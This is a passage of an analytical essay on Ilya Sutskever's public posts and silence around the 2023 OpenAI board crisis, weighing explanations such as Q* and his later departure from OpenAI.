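The October post on intelligence makes good sense even if it wasn't about Altman. Sutskever may have been advising himself or the people around him. He had spent his career among people hired for being exceptionally clever, and such people need a warning against overvaluing cleverness more than most. The joke fits that audience because it treats them as beginners on skis.

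He may also have been thinking about what happens when machines become more intelligent than people. He had told Heaven that he expected this, and that a superintelligence would see things we can't. When Heaven thought the interview was over, he brought up whether there would still be a place for humans, and said that many people might choose to become part AI to keep up. Heaven asked whether he would do it himself, and he said maybe. Someone who values human beings mainly for their intelligence will have a hard time in that future, because machines will have more of it. This reading explains why he wrote "human qualities", which would be a strange phrase in a complaint about one man.

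A third possibility is that he was expressing a view about how minds work, that intelligence alone isn't enough to act well. He expressed a similar view in his November 2025 interview with Patel, where he described a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man was still articulate, could solve small puzzles and did well on tests, but he had become terrible at making decisions. He took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial choices.

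Sutskever compared emotion to a value function. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a score, and in the simplest version the score comes only at the end of the task. If the task takes thousands of steps, the program learns nothing until it has finished, and then has to work out which steps caused the result. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing, for example, knows that something has gone wrong without playing on to checkmate. Sutskever suggested that emotions do something similar for people, and that evolution built them in. On this view, the man with brain damage could still reason about his socks, but he had lost the feeling by which people know they have thought about a choice for long enough.

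*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, criticized this part of the conversation. One patient is weak evidence for a theory of emotion. An injury that removes a person's feelings may also damage the ability to plan or weigh consequences, in which case we can't tell which loss ruined the patient's decisions.

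Even if Sutskever is right about emotion, his example fits the intelligence post better than the empathy post. The man couldn't run his own life, but Sutskever didn't describe him as unkind to anyone. Sutskever also didn't link these remarks to his 2023 posts, and he may have formed the view later.

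## The posts during and after the board crisis, and the silence that followed

Sutskever wrote nothing in public about Altman's dismissal in the first weekend after it. On Monday 20 November 2023 he posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, that he loved what they had built together, and that he would do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman replied with hearts. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported both the post and Sutskever's signature on the staff letter.

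### Regret, then joy

Sutskever said he regretted taking part, but he didn't say that the board had been wrong about Altman. His remark about harm concerns what the dismissal did to the company. He could have written the same words if he had decided that he'd misjudged Altman, or if he still thought Altman should go but had just watched the company fall into crisis over a weekend.

The staff letter was much harsher. Its signatories told the directors that they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees" and complained that the board had given no evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Sutskever signed it, although he had given the outside directors 52 pages of such evidence. He can hardly have agreed with everything in the letter, and probably signed because bringing Altman back looked like the only way to keep the staff.

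His testimony mostly supports the view that he regretted the damage. In the deposition he said he hadn't expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, so their revolt must have shocked him. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he defended his part in the dismissal at the 2026 trial, which would be odd if he had concluded in 2023 that Altman was innocent.

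Sutskever posted the apology while Altman was still out and apparently on his way to Microsoft, not after Altman returned, as Mollman (2023) wrote in *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever—the OpenAI chief scientist who helped fire*. The timing also matters because an apology after Altman's return might look like an attempt to appease a boss who was back in charge. Sutskever may instead have been trying to save the company, or his own standing with his colleagues.

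On Wednesday 22 November, after the news of Altman's return, Sutskever wrote, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am". Mollman quoted the post in an article later that week. The sentence is so extravagant that a suspicious reader could take it as forced, especially since Sutskever had just lost his board seat and Altman, whom he had secretly built a case against, was chief executive again. But two days earlier nearly everyone at OpenAI had been threatening to leave, so Sutskever had good reason to be relieved whatever he thought of Altman.

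In his public statement on returning, Altman wrote of Sutskever, "I harbor zero ill will towards him", and said he hoped they would keep working together.

### "The beatings will continue until morale improves"

In early December Sutskever posted again, quoting the old joke "the beatings will continue until morale improves". The post is less well documented than the two from November. As people usually repeat it, he said he had learned many lessons in the past month, one of which was how often this phrase applies when it shouldn't.

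The joke is written as a notice from a boss who doesn't realize that he is the reason his people are miserable. The beatings cause the low morale they are supposed to fix, so they never end. People put the notice on office walls to mock managers who respond to unhappiness with more of whatever caused it.

If the usual version is right, Sutskever was saying that he had recently seen the joke come true, not announcing beatings or saying that he was getting one. He didn't say where he had seen it, and he had been on both sides of it that month. He was a director with power over everyone at the company until 21–22 November, and after that an employee under the chief executive he had tried to remove.

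One can read the post as a complaint that OpenAI was punishing Sutskever. On 8 December the news site Business Insider reported that he was in limbo and had recently become "invisible" at the company, wording that Mollman repeated the next day. Someone who reads that first will naturally assume Sutskever was the one taking the beatings. But he may have been staying away by choice, and nothing in Mollman's account of the report describes a punishment. Altman's friendly statement also suggests that Sutskever wasn't being punished, although chief executives sometimes say friendly things about people they are pushing out.

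The joke also fits the board rather well. The dismissal upset the staff, and the directors at first responded by appointing an outsider, Emmett Shear, and holding firm even when nearly all the employees threatened to leave. On this reading, Sutskever was criticizing something he had helped to do. That fits the talk of lessons, since people mostly say they have learned a lesson when they have made a mistake.

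He could also have been laughing at himself. Strangers had spent three weeks attacking him online, first for removing Altman and then for changing sides, and he may have been attacking himself as well. Or he may have had several of these things in mind, which would explain why he said the phrase applies so often. The reference to his own lessons makes it slightly more likely that he meant the board's conduct, but this depends on a wording that isn't certain. Mollman's 9 December article about how awkward Sutskever's position had become doesn't mention the post.

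His work still appeared. On 14 December the Superalignment team published a paper he had co-written on whether a weak AI model can supervise a much stronger one. The researchers used a GPT-2-level model to train GPT-4, as a stand-in for people trying to train a superintelligence, and found that GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model. Sutskever may have finished his part well before the crisis, so the paper doesn't show that he was working in December.

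### "What did Ilya see?"

By then people were reading his silence as closely as his posts. In the week of Altman's return, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, asked on X, "what did Ilya see?" Elon Musk replied, "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam. What was it?" Mollman's report of 25 November gives the posts in this order. Manning puts Musk's post first and says Andreessen's phrase went viral afterwards, but Mollman's account is more reliable because it was written at the time.

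The question "What did Ilya see?" assumes that Sutskever saw something in particular. Musk also assumed that it had frightened Sutskever and that this fear explained his vote. No one had established any of this. A person can also decide to remove a chief executive after many small incidents, none of them frightening.

Musk gave his argument at a New York Times conference soon afterwards. He said that Sutskever "has a strong moral compass" and "really sweats it over questions of what is right", so if he had felt strongly enough to fire Altman, the world should know why. Musk had known him since 2015 and may well have been right about his character. But a conscientious man might act just as decisively against a boss he thought was lying. Musk also ran a competing company, xAI, and wanted to hire Sutskever. He replied "or xAI" when somebody on X suggested that Sutskever join Tesla.

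The board had explained the dismissal with one vague sentence about candor, which left much open to speculation. Sutskever had written two short posts about his feelings. In December, Zvi discussed several accounts of the dismissal in *AI #41* and remarked that none properly explained why the directors had refused to give better reasons.

### Q*

People most often guessed that he had seen Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a research project at OpenAI. Reuters reported on 22 November that several researchers had written to the board before Altman's dismissal, warning of a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

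Q* could reportedly solve elementary-school math problems, which was interesting because the language models of the time were unreliable at even simpler tasks. When AI Week (2023), a newsletter, asked Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to write a one followed by a hundred zeroes, Claude wrote far too many. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and a single wrong step in a calculation can spoil everything after it.

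OpenAI hadn't said how Q* worked. The newsletter repeated a guess from Ars Technica that OpenAI was combining a language model with the kind of tree search used by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In a tree search, a program considers several possible next moves, then several replies to each, and searches further along the branches that look promising. For a math problem, the moves would be steps in a solution. The program could abandon a bad step before building a whole answer on it, and OpenAI could then use reinforcement learning to train the model on the search's results. The Ars Technica writer still thought that a truly general reasoning engine would need a more fundamental innovation, and that finding one might take a while.

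Q* looks like a real research advance and a good indication of where OpenAI was heading. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the company had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Public chatbots passed elementary-school math long ago. So Sutskever may have seen an early version of something important in autumn 2023, but that doesn't mean it scared him or that he voted to remove Altman because of it. According to AI Week, Sutskever's own team created Q*. Researchers are sometimes alarmed by their own results, but he had been working toward such results for years.

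Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, arguing in part that there was a strong case for considering Q* to be AGI. Altman responded, "Ilya has not seen AGI. None of us have seen AGI." According to Analytics India Magazine, he also said that OpenAI was bad at keeping secrets and that Q* was one of many leaks, but that he wasn't ready to talk about the project.

Altman had a commercial reason to deny that OpenAI had built AGI, because the company's agreement with Microsoft left AGI out of the technology that Microsoft could use. His denial also doesn't rule out a result that was worrying but fell short of AGI. But his point about leaks is a good one. Hundreds of people worked at OpenAI, reporters were calling many of them, and many have since left, some of them angry about safety. If the company had been hiding a machine with human-level intelligence in November 2023, somebody would probably have given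 a convincing account of it by now.

### What the directors said

Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal, told the Wall Street Journal soon afterward that it "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust". She had taken part in the discussions, so her word counts for far more than Musk's or Andreessen's. She also had a decision to defend, but it isn't clear that citing a lack of trust made it look more respectable. The board had already made a charge of dishonesty without giving examples, and it had won almost no support.

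Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the board never said it was firing Altman over safety. He felt sure that if it had said so and laid out a case, the whole conversation would have gone differently, above all among the employees, whose reaction decided the outcome. He added that Altman and Brockman also believed in AI safety, so one couldn't simply divide the two sides into capitalists and people afraid of doom.

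Aaronson's argument counts against the idea that a frightening discovery led to the dismissal. The directors were quickly losing their staff, many of whom had joined OpenAI because they took the dangers of AI seriously. Telling them about a real danger was the one thing that might have changed their minds. Even if the directors thought the discovery too sensitive to announce, or their lawyers told them to keep quiet, they could have told Shear in private. After checking, he said that the dismissal was not over any specific disagreement about safety.

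In December, The New Yorker gave a more ordinary account, which Zvi quotes. Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with the board's discussions said that Altman would "play them off against each other by lying about what other people thought", and that he had done such things for years. Someone familiar with Altman's side said he admitted to being "ham-fisted" about it but denied trying to manipulate the board. Zvi thought this was "a damn good reason to fire the CEO".

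This is very close to what Sutskever later said under oath about Altman's treatment of the company's executives. By his own account, what Ilya saw was largely screenshots from Mira Murati. His testimony also explains the timing without Q*. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and he said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Worries about AI may have made him take the lying more seriously, but a discovery in the autumn of 2023 can't have given him the idea of removing Altman, which he'd had since at least the previous autumn.

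### The departure post

Sutskever's absence from the office after the crisis fed speculation about what he knew of OpenAI's operations and its safety, as Semafor noted.

His silence is what one would expect if he had fallen out with the people who ran the company. It is also hard to reconcile with Musk's view of him. If Sutskever had a strong moral compass and had seen something dangerous to the public, he should have found it very hard to say nothing for six months, and even harder to do what he did next.

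On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced he was leaving OpenAI. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and his own successor, Jakub Pachocki. He said his next project was personally meaningful to him and that he would share details in due time. Fortune (2024) took the statement to mean that worries about safety hadn't prompted him to leave.

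A farewell message is poor evidence of what someone thinks of an employer, even when its literal meaning is clear. Sutskever was praising the leadership of two men he had written documents against. Vox reported the same week that OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Altman said OpenAI had never done this, and he dropped the provision. Sutskever had a great deal of money at stake, though nobody has shown that it affected what he wrote. He probably left some reservations out of the message, since five weeks later he founded a company that promised to avoid "product cycles".

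Sutskever ended this post with "So long, and thanks for everything", which sounds like "So long, and thanks for all the fish", the dolphins' farewell in Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. That line is one of the best-known jokes in science fiction, and people in technology often use it when they change jobs. Readers looking for a hidden warning could still find one here, because the dolphins leave knowing that Earth is about to be demolished, and humans have mistaken all their warnings for tricks.

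His reassurance seems to have convinced few people. Fortune reported that "What did Ilya see?" was again a common refrain. In *‘What did he see???’*, Ettinger reported for the Daily Dot that some people thought the departing researchers had seen something they didn't like. Jan Leike's resignation within hours added to the speculation, as did OpenAI's demonstration of a new version of ChatGPT the day before.

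On 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and had finally reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* collects these posts. Zvi saw the two resignations as part of a longstanding pattern of safety researchers leaving the company.

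So there was a serious dispute about safety at OpenAI by then, and anyone who suspected one was right. But Leike was complaining about priorities and resources over a long period. He didn't mention any frightening discovery, and he was speaking only for himself. Sutskever had led the same team and may have agreed with him completely, but he had written that he was confident in the company, and he didn't retract that statement when Leike's posts appeared.

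### Plainer posts

Sutskever has since used the account differently. In July 2025 he posted a message to the staff and investors of his new company, Safe Superintelligence. He wrote that Daniel Gross had left on 29 June, that he himself was now chief executive, and that Daniel Levy was president. In response to rumors that other companies wanted to buy the business, he said he was flattered but intended to see the work through, adding, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do."

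He still didn't reveal the most interesting part, what they know how to do, but nobody had to guess whom he was writing about or why. In November 2025, a few days after his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he returned to X to clarify a point he felt hadn't come across. Some listeners had thought he meant that making AI systems bigger would soon stop working. He wrote that it would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.
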